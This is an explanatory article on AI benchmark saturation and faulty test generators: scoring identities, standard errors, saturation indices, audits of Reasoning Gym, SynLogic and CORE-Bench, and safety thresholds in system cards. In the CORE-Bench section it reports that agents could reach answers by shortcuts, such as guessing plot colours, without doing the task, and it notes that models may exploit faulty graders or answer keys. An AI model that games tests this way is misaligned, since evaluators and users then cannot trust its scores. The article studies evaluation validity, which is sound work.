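# Benchmark saturation and corrected test generators: when a higher score reflects a fairer test, an easier test or a better model

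## What is a benchmark score, and what does a test generator do?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with rules for running and grading them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, regulators and forecasters use the scores to judge what the model can do. They usually see the headline score, which is the percentage of items the model passed. When a benchmark's maintainers find wrong answer keys, unclear questions or faulty grading code, they correct them and publish new scores, which are usually higher. Readers then have to work out how much of the rise came from the model and how much came from changes to the test.

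Five parts produce a headline score. An item is one question or task. Its reference answer, or key, is the result that the benchmark's creators consider correct. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, a second AI model or a person, decides whether a reply passes. The harness is the software that presents each item to the model, gives it tools and limits, and collects the reply. The fifth part is the model itself, the only one most people think of when they read the score.

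The other four matter more than one might expect, even on a benchmark as simple as GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, lists four popular code libraries in its post *why benchmarking is hard*. Each library uses a different prompt for these questions, and their default settings for the model's randomness range from none to fairly high. When Epoch AI ran one model under different prompts and settings, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance alone could explain that spread on so few questions. A reply to a GPQA-Diamond item that lacks the required "Answer:" followed by a letter scores zero, and Epoch AI notes that a model with bad formatting can therefore score below random guessing.

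The harness matters more for agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real bugs from public software projects and grades each repair by running the project's tests. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The items used can vary too. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), calls all these choices the evaluation protocol: which items to include, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different protocols.

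### A generator in four steps

Benchmark authors can write items by hand, but many use a test generator, a program that produces items, and usually their reference answers, from templates or rules. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released a library of more than 100 generators because fixed sets of questions are limited in size and models soon memorise them. A generator can produce an unlimited number of new items. Its settings also let an author make the items harder (a longer word, a larger graph) or change the wording without changing the difficulty.

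Suppose an author wants to test whether an AI assistant can search a mailbox. The author creates a made-up mailbox of a few hundred messages, sets today's date to 30 November, and writes one template: "How many emails arrived in the last N days, counting today?" The generator then takes four steps.

1. **Sample the values.** The program draws N at random from 1 to 30 and gets 3.
2. **Write the prompt.** It puts the value into the template: "How many emails arrived in the last 3 days, counting today?"
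3. **Compute the answer.** Another piece of code works out that the three days begin on 28 November and counts the messages from that date on. There are two on the 28th, five on the 29th and one on the 30th, so it stores 8 as the key.
4. **Grade the reply.** The model searches the mailbox and replies. The grader picks out the number in the reply and compares it with 8.

The same template yields more items with other values of N. Authors normally run the generator once and freeze its output, so that every model gets the same questions. Repairing the generator therefore means running it again, and unless the author keeps the same random draws, the new suite will contain different items as well as corrected ones.

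Real generators follow the same plan but are more complex. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tests office assistants on five simulated databases, including a calendar and an inbox of 500 emails. Its 690 tasks come from 69 handwritten templates, with ten tasks generated from each. Each template has a function that works out what the databases should contain once the task is done properly. The grader compares that with what they do contain, so an assistant may take any route to the result. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) is a library of 50 generators, each of which takes a random seed and a difficulty setting and returns the prompt, the reference answer and the scoring function together. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), which consists of visual puzzles, adds a solver or verifier for each type of task to check the answer after the third step.

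The design's weak point is between the second and third steps. Both start from the same N but run through different code, so the author has to make sure they agree. Suppose the code for the third step subtracts N from today's date when it should subtract N − 1. For N = 3, the count then starts on 27 November and includes four extra messages, so the key becomes 12. But the prompt still reads "the last 3 days, counting today", and the right answer to that is 8. Styles and Miller (2026) report this same error in their own benchmark in *WorkBench Revisited*. The key is wrong for every item from the template, except those where no mail arrived on the extra day. Sileo and colleagues, who audited other people's generators as well as their own, concluded that generating items by program does not guarantee that they are correct.

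Programs that write unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of software behaves as it should, are generators too. The generator picks some inputs, runs a trusted solution on them, and stores the outputs as the answer key. A model's code passes if its outputs match the key. A bug in the trusted solution, or an input that the task description had ruled out, causes the same problem as the wrong date in the mailbox.

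Hand-written benchmarks have the same faults. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks that agents carry out on the command line. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research results, a grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The main difference is that a mistake in one of WorkBench's templates can spoil ten items, while a mistake in a hand-written item usually spoils only that one.

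### False failures, false passes and the ceiling

Faults in a test can raise or lower the score. A false failure occurs when a fault in the item, the key or the grader makes correct work count as wrong. For example, a model that correctly answers 8 loses the point if the key lists 12. A false pass occurs when such a fault makes wrong work count as correct. For example, a grader that checks only whether the reply contains the character 8 will accept 18. A wrong key can cause both, because a model that makes the generator's mistake of starting the count on the 27th will also answer 12 and get the point.

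To see what this does to a headline score, sort the items into three groups. Let f be the share of items that wrongly reject correct answers, and p the share that accept correct answers but accept some wrong ones as well. The remaining share, 1 − f − p, is sound. An item with both faults, such as one with a wrong key, goes into the first group, so that no item counts twice. Now let a be the model's pass rate on the sound items, g its pass rate on the items that wrongly reject, and h its pass rate on the items that wrongly accept. The headline score is the average over all items, so

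observed score = (1 − f − p)·a + f·g + p·h

This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any model on any test once each item has been assigned to a group. The shares f and p depend only on the test, while the three pass rates also depend on the model and the harness. For example, a tight limit on the number of steps will lower a.

In a hypothetical mailbox suite of 1,000 items, 80 have a wrong answer key and 30 use the lax grader. A model passes 801 of the 890 sound items (90%), none of the 80 with a wrong key, and all 30 with the lax grader. Its headline score is 83.1% (831 of 1,000), lower than its 90% on the sound items.

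A perfect system would not reach 100% on this suite either. It passes every sound item, so a = 1. It also passes every item with the lax grader, since those accept correct answers along with wrong ones, so h = 1. On the 80 items with a wrong key its correct answers count as wrong, so g = 0. The identity then gives

ceiling = (1 − f − p) + 0 + p = 1 − f

or 92% in the example. The share p has dropped out: lax items flatter weak models but leave the ceiling where it was. Close to the ceiling a suite stops separating good systems from better ones, the state that evaluators call saturation.

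The assumption that g = 0 fails when a fault rejects only some correct answers, as with the missing file location in Terminal-Bench, where an agent might happen to choose the place where the tests look for the file. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake as the generator or was trained on the answer key. A model could score 95% on the mailbox suite only by giving wrong answers that match wrong keys, so that score would be more worrying than impressive. In a real benchmark, nobody knows f and p in advance, so someone has to inspect the items to estimate them.

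### Why did the score go up?

Suppose the author then announces a repaired generator, and the next published score rises from 83.1% to 90.0%. The increase has at least three possible explanations.

| What happened | f | p | a | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8% | 3% | 90% | 83.1% |
| Fairer test: the author corrects the keys and the grader; same model | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90.0% |
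| Easier test: the author narrows N to between 1 and 3 and leaves the faults in; same model | 8% | 3% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Better model: the author changes nothing that matters | 8% | 3% | 97.8% | 90.0% |

(Where faulty items remain, g = 0 and h = 1.) The second row assumes that the model passes the repaired items at the same rate as the others, which may not be true. The bigger problem is that the last two rows have identical numbers. The pass rate a rises both when the model improves and when the items get simpler, so we can't tell from the score alone which one happened.

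Actual repairs are less clear-cut than the table, because one edit can fix an error and also remove part of the task. The author could fix the wrong date by rewriting the prompt as "How many emails have arrived since 28 November?" and recomputing the key to match. The prompt and key would then agree, but the model would no longer have to work out the date. Whether that edit corrects the test or makes it easier depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

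Anthropic describes a mixed rise of this kind on CORE-Bench. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found rigid grading, unclear task descriptions and some tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After the team fixed bugs and moved to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. The model had not changed, so none of the 53-point gain came from a better model. Anthropic does not say how much came from fairer grading and how much from the looser harness.

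Tests often change quietly, meaning that the change isn't mentioned in the chart, abstract or leaderboard row where people read the score. "Quietly" implies nothing about intent, and the change may be carefully documented elsewhere. The abstract of *WorkBench Revisited* compares GPT-4's 43% in 2024 with 98% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The model, the harness and part of the answer key all changed between the two figures. The abstract mentions an updated benchmark with better data and code, but not the size of the effect. The appendix reports that Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 on both versions and found it eight points higher on the corrected one. They warned against comparing 2024 scores directly with those of 2026.

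## Why does a suite stop being informative near its ceiling, and what can it still show?

Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on WorkBench, failing about 14 of 690 tasks. A rival at 97% would fail about 21, so ranking the two depends on a difference of about seven tasks, some of which may be faulty. Every suite near its ceiling has this problem.

A score is an average, and another 500 items of the same kind would have produced a slightly different one. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a model that passes a share p of n items,

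SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 0.76 points at 97% and 0.63 points at 98%. If the two models are tested on separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.76² + 0.63²), or 0.99 points. A one-point gap is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) rates as very weak evidence. The conventional threshold is 1.96 standard errors (95% confidence), which requires about 1,900 items for a one-point gap.

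Even a suite of 1,900 items would detect a true one-point difference only about half the time, because chance shrinks the observed gap as often as it widens it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests starting from the number of items, working out the smallest difference the suite can detect, and then deciding whether the suite is worth running. For a model at 97% on 500 items, the smallest improvement the suite would detect 80% of the time is about 2.4 points, out of the three points the model has left to gain.

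### Why easy items carry so little information

Near the ceiling, a suite becomes worse at distinguishing strong models because the differences between their scores shrink faster than the standard error. Measured in points, the standard error falls from 2.2 for a model scoring 50% to 0.76 for one scoring 97%.

Improvements that are equally large in terms of the odds of passing are harder to detect near the ceiling. Going from 50% to 60% raises a model's odds from 1 to 1.5 passes per failure, and going from 97% to 98% raises them from about 32 to 49. Both steps multiply the odds by about 1.5, but on 500 items the first is 3.2 standard errors and the second is only one.

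Statisticians often use the logarithm of these odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a scale of ability. If all items are equally hard, which is a simplification, the standard error on that scale is

1 / √(n·p(1 − p))

or about 0.09 at 50% and 0.26 at 97%. A suite would need about 4,300 items to place a model at 97% as precisely as 500 items place a model at 50%.

The term p(1 − p) is largest when a pass and a failure are equally likely, and it is zero when the result is certain. An item that every model passes therefore doesn't help show which model is better. Adding 500 such items to the 500-item suite would raise scores of 97% and 98% to 98.5% and 99%, but the comparison would still rest on the same 15 failures against 10. Items with wrong keys that every model fails are just as useless for ranking. A longer suite helps only if the new items are hard enough for some models to fail and sound enough for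 a good model to pass.

Running both models on the same items also helps, provided the analyst compares them item by item. Items that both pass or both fail then cancel out. If A and B are the two models' results on each item,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same items are hard for both models, as they usually are, and it removes noise from the comparison without further evaluation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends this paired comparison as a general practice.

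In the most favourable case for our two models, the better one fails ten items and the weaker one fails those same ten plus five more. The standard error of the gap then falls from 0.99 to 0.44 points, but the comparison rests on only five items. If the models were equally good, all five would favour the same model one time in 16, which just misses the 95% standard. Six would meet it, so 600 items could be enough instead of 1,900. Real pairs of models lie between these extremes. *evalci* (2026), a code library for comparing models, lets the user enter the share of items whose difficulty affects both models and then estimates the required number of items by simulation.

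This assumes that the choice of items is the only source of noise, which is optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### An index of saturation

Evaluators do not agree on when to call a test saturated. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a test saturated when more than half of the models under evaluation score above 80%. On SNIPS, a set of smart-home requests to sort into seven types, 32 of 41 models did, including some that performed very poorly elsewhere. The rule is easy to apply, but its result depends on which models the evaluator includes, and it does not account for the number of test items.

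In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compare the score gaps between only the leading models with the noise. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach its observed ceiling. If those models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

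Their index uses the score of the top model, s₁, and that of the k-th model, sₖ (normally the fifth), on a benchmark of n items:

n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + sₖ(1 − sₖ)/n_eff )

R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the scores of the top and fifth models, measured in standard errors. S equals 1 when the two are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues label an index below 0.01 very low, below 0.3 low, below 0.7 moderate, below 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

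The unusual part of the formula is α. At α = 1, the formula contains the ordinary standard error. The default replaces the number of items with its square root, so 500 items count as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost automatically.

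The choice of α can change the classification from high saturation to low, even when the scores and items stay the same. Suppose the top and fifth models score 98% and 96% on 500 items. At the default α, the standard error of the gap is 5.1 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. At α = 1, the standard error is 1.1 points, R is 1.86 and the index is 0.03, which counts as low.

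Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks in an appendix. The last two columns below are recalculated from their figures by multiplying R by the fourth root of n.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, top to fifth (points) | Index at α = 0.5 | R at α = 1 | Index at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 | 0.70 (high) |
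| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 | below 0.001 (very low) |

Neither setting's labels match an ordinary significance test. The gap on LiveCodeBench is 2.9 ordinary standard errors, which most researchers would accept as real, but the default rates its saturation as high. The gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors, which they would not accept, but α = 1 rates its saturation as low. Chance explains part of this mismatch. If five equally good models were tested on separate sets of items, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 1.6 standard errors, and α = 1 would turn that into an index of 0.07. So α = 1 is too strict for this formula, but the statistics give no particular reason to replace it with 0.5.

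A sensitivity check in the paper supports this. When Akhtar and colleagues switched α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. When they used the third model in place of the fifth, 48.3% kept their label. They add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label, though at least three of the five in the table move further. The index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but any count of "highly saturated" benchmarks depends heavily on α.

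### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

Akhtar and colleagues report that 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. They took the benchmarks mainly from large developers' evaluation reports, and 23 researchers recorded each one's properties.

The figure of 29 combines saturation with stagnation. The index does not measure closeness to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the top score as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%, and the appendix describes that case as stagnation. Scores could plateau at 79% because a fifth of the items reject correct answers, in which case correcting the answer keys would raise scores at once. They could also plateau because current models cannot solve the remaining fifth, in which case only better models would raise them. The index would be the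 same in both cases, so anyone planning a repair has to inspect the items to find out which it is.

Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of the index when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. Among benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The formula for the index includes test-set size, and a larger test set gives a lower index for the same scores, so part of the association with size is built into the formula.

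Several popular defences against saturation showed no measurable benefit. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones (31 against 28). The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46, so there is no clear sign here that templated tests saturate sooner. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age.

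Private test sets showed no advantage either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether secrecy helps. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the hypothesis that private test sets help as rejected.

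Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked test data. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. Models may exploit the faults, or people may have had longer to find faults in the older benchmarks.

### What CORE-Bench could still measure

A saturated score can also mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that this is good news if the benchmark is valid. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test whether CORE-Bench Hard is valid. Regrading this benchmark in December 2025 helped lift Claude Opus 4.5's score to 95%. In each of the benchmark's 45 tasks, an agent is meant to answer questions about a paper's results by running the paper's code.

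Nadgir and colleagues had language models flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, from passes as well as failures, then checked the flagged tasks and all the failed ones by hand. Fifteen tasks contained errors: seven had faulty grading, four were impossible to solve, three had unclear questions and one had a wrong answer key. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. For example, one question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the default order in which a common plotting library assigns colours. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks needed attention.

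The faults had been hard to find because earlier, weaker agents often got stuck on incompatible software versions and never reached the steps where a shortcut or a grading error would have mattered. A suite may therefore become properly testable only at about the time it stops ranking the best models.

Nadgir and colleagues produced the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1 by removing 16 tasks, editing 15 and adding ten. Accuracy stayed saturated. Of 20 combinations of model and agent software, one scored 100% and several others missed a single task. Because the team had closed the shortcuts it knew of, the scores are decent evidence that the agents can do the work. But with only 39 tasks, the 95% interval for the perfect score reaches down to 91%.

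Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), with 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, to test whether the skill carried over to other fields. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100%, and the top five were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers conclude that saturation carries over. But with 19 tasks, each task is worth 5.3 points, and the interval around 84.2% runs from 62.4% to 94.5%. Most agents of roughly similar ability would be indistinguishable on such a test. The researchers also dropped the last five tasks after reviewing only failures, which can itself raise scores. For both suites they used the significance test of Akhtar and colleagues with α = 0.5, but that choice doesn't affect the CORE-Bench OOD result, because the top five remain indistinguishable at α = 1.

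Other measurements on v1.1 still separated the agents:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less.
- **Reliability.** Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent from run to run, although five agents are few. The agents passed 93% of the time on average but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A user who wants to know which answers to check would get no help from it.
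- **Agent software.** GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, an open-source alternative. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent. Even the version mattered: GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher under one release of Codex CLI than under a later one.

The results for agent software are differences in accuracy, and they show that a suite can be saturated for the best combinations of model and agent software and still separate the rest. Total scores can also hide differences on individual tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and a third tool, OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A developer could learn more from those 12 tasks than from the two identical scores.

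Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether an agent helps people with this kind of work. They chose one published result to reproduce from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Five co-authors each worked on ten of the papers, five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and five without any generative AI, in random order and with a three-hour limit per session. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long (p = 0.002). The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after the initial setup.

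The speed-up is large, but the evidence for it is limited to five people who co-wrote the paper and knew when they had help. The papers they reproduced were also relatively easy to rerun, since the selection rules required available data and less than about 45 minutes of computing. The study measured time but did not independently check whether each reproduction was right. None of the 20 papers was a CORE-Bench task, so this was a new experiment on the same kind of work. The researchers learned from the saturated suite where such an experiment would be worthwhile, but they couldn't have measured the speed-up with it.

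### The case for retiring a benchmark

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field keeps too many old tests in use. Developers have little reason to drop a test that makes their models look good, and changing the test disrupts leaderboards and undermines earlier claims. While old tests stay in use, people spend money on runs that teach them little, and readers mistake high scores for progress.

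San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven grounds for retiring a benchmark: saturation, contamination (models have memorised the items), statistical bias (for example, a model can score well by always giving the most common answer), a high rate of errors in the answer key, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and words or labels whose meaning has shifted over time. Some of these call only for partial retirement, in which the maintainers repair or remove the bad items and keep the rest. A task that no longer matters usually calls for full retirement. San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about when to retire a benchmark.

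Developers often retire a benchmark by no longer mentioning it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or for MATH-500 in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Indian models get their strongest results on those two tests, so those results can't be compared with the frontier models' scores. According to the paper, a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may leave one out because of cost or because the score is poor.

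Nadgir and colleagues object to the habit of retiring a test and replacing it with a harder one, because it discards everything a test can show besides accuracy. Their audit gives another reason to keep an old suite, since capable agents have already exposed many of its faults, whereas a new suite has faults that nobody has found yet. Repairs will not make a saturated suite rank the leading models, so it is sensible to stop using it for that purpose but keep it for as long as someone needs to compare costs, weaker models or different agent software.

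To rank models, evaluators need items that strong models fail. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counts GPQA, a science test, among the saturated benchmarks and attributes their saturation to a shared reliance on text-only questions that experts can answer within hours and a program can grade. It recommends giving up at least one of those features. In an informal trial, Epoch AI staff photographed the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%. Epoch AI also favours optimisation tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, because a system can keep improving after it passes the best human result. Such benchmarks take more time and money to build.

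### When the saturated suite is a safety test

Developers use some benchmarks to rule out a danger. For example, they assume that any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack could also solve a set of practice exercises, so a model that fails the exercises can't carry out the attack. Once a model passes, the developer can't tell from the score whether it is dangerous, because the exercises are easier than a real attack and a model slightly beyond the suite gets the same score as one far beyond it.

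Faulty items matter more when a score is used to rule out a dangerous capability than on a leaderboard. If a developer treats any score below 95% as ruling the capability out, but wrong answer keys cap scores at 92%, even a perfect attacker would be judged harmless. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case for governance, because it creates false confidence that a question about a capability is settled.

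Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical review of that model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), notes that the model scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of security exercises, when given 30 attempts at each. It quotes Anthropic's admission that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression." The tests of whether the model could do AI research by itself were also nearing their ceiling. In one, an experimental setup made a program 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the review, Anthropic then based its judgment on autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on general impressions.

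Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, describes a recent decision of this kind. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The summary bases this on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, rather than on a score below a pass mark. It argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. On AI research, Anthropic cites internal measures that show no sustained doubling in the pace of its work due to AI, and consistent findings from outside testers.

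This kind of evidence has no ceiling, but it depends on judgment. Doubts about the earlier model also carry over to the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 put that model below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty". A weakness that experts saw in a few exercises may also disappear when users find better ways to work with the model.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later card, the blogger thezvi raised the further objection that Anthropic had not made clear how high its test results would have to go before it decided that a model had reached CB-2. thezvi agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of that threshold. Anthropic had teams of experts work on open-ended biology problems with the model, and graders marked their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so this test is far from saturated. The graders also estimated that reproducing the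 work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

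## How do test generators go wrong?

In a generated suite, the items that reject correct answers often share a cause, such as one faulty line of code. Sileo and colleagues looked for such faults in two collections besides their own: Reasoning Gym, a library by Stojanovski and colleagues, and SynLogic, a 2025 set of logic-puzzle generators. They confirmed material defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators.

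The team searched for faults in two ways. GPT-5.5, and later GPT-5.6, reviewed the source code, prompts, answer keys and graders. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered sample items at the two lowest difficulty settings, where a wrong answer is more likely to point to a fault in the test. Whenever Haiku got less than full marks, a stronger model reviewed the item, and then a person did. The team reproduced each confirmed fault by hand instead of accepting a model's verdict as proof. They then reduced the fault to a minimal example and wrote a regression test, an automatic check that fails if the fault returns.

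Sampling could not reveal graders that accept wrong answers, because Haiku would get full marks from them, so only the code review could find this fault. Sileo and colleagues also acknowledge that their audits of the other two collections were neither independent nor blinded. They had built a competing collection and corrected it repeatedly before publishing, but examined the others only in retrospect. Their counts are good evidence that such faults occur, but not that one library is worse than another. The counts are of faulty generators, and anywhere from a few to nearly all of the items from a faulty generator can be bad.

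### Four points of failure

A generator samples values, writes a prompt, computes the answer and grades the reply. The audit found faults at every step.

A generator may sample values that describe a problem with no solution. One Reasoning Gym task gives all but one of the angles of a convex polygon and asks for the last. The generator checks only that the missing angle is positive. If the given angles of a four-sided shape are 40, 50 and 60 degrees, the fourth would have to be 210, but no convex polygon has an angle above 180. The task still accepts 210 as the correct answer and marks a model wrong for saying that the shape can't exist.

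Other values allow several solutions. Reasoning Gym's version of Survo, a number-grid puzzle, stores one filled grid without checking that it is the only valid one. The grader compares each reply with that grid cell by cell, so it rejects any other valid grid. Sileo and colleagues excluded cases like this because a better grader could accept every valid answer, so their count of 13 omits some cases where correct answers are marked wrong.

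At the second step, the prompt may omit or contradict information the program uses to produce the answer key. A Reasoning Gym calendar task asks for the number of business days between two dates but prints the starting year for both. An interval from 20 December 2024 to 10 January 2025 would be printed as ending on 10 January 2024, while the key would still count to 10 January 2025. A SynLogic task describes replacement objects only by size and material, but may then ask about their colour or smell, which the program has chosen but the prompt doesn't mention. The correct answer is then "unknown", but the key gives a different answer.

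SynLogic's Futoshiki generator has a more damaging fault. Futoshiki players fill a grid with numbers so that none repeats in a row or column and every "greater than" or "less than" sign between cells holds. The generator fills in a valid grid, then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. With the default four signs, the stored answer satisfies all of them only one time in 16.

At the third step, the program may compute the wrong answer to a sound prompt. Reasoning Gym's syllogism checker leaves out a rule of valid inference, so it accepts arguments such as "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all dogs are cats". A SynLogic arithmetic task evaluates repeated powers from left to right, so it gets 64 for 2\*\*3\*\*2. By the usual convention, the answer is 2 to the power of 9, or 512.

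Finally, the grader may accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In a true-or-false task about Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, Reasoning Gym's grader converts both the reply and the answer key with a Python function that returns "true" for any non-empty text. Even the key "False" becomes true, so every non-empty reply gets full credit. In another task, the model has to find an input for a program. The grader compares the reply with a stored input instead of running the program, so it rejects other inputs that work just as well.

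### The River Crossing dispute

In June 2025 an unsolvable puzzle became part of a public argument about whether AI models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles of adjustable size and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. They interpreted this as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

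In the River Crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs and three people in larger ones.

Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three. Computer scientists had known this limit for decades from a similar puzzle, in which cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank. *LLM+AL* (2025) cites John McCarthy's 1998 list of variants, in which five of each can cross with three seats but six can't. Efimova proved the limit in *River Crossing Problems* (2018). The proof for a smaller case, four of each and two seats, shows the method. The rules allow 26 arrangements of people and boat, but only 11, including the start, can be reached from the start, and the finish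 isn't one of them.

The same limit applies to the actors and agents puzzle. Wherever an agent is present, every actor there must be with their own agent, so actors can't outnumber agents there. Any solution to it would therefore also solve the missionaries' puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed the same limits directly for actors and agents.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that Apple had tested River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution, and scored every attempt as a failure. The comment credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. This criticism still held, because it rests on a proof that anyone can check. In a revised version of the Apple paper,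 Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, explaining that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure".

Lawsen also claimed that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but quoted no reply in which a model did so. Removing the impossible sizes did not eliminate the failures, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

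Another criticism concerned Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another in at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated ten tokens (word fragments) per move. At that rate, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed, so a model could not have written out the full solution. The criticism was right for 13 or more disks, and the revised paper drops those sizes.

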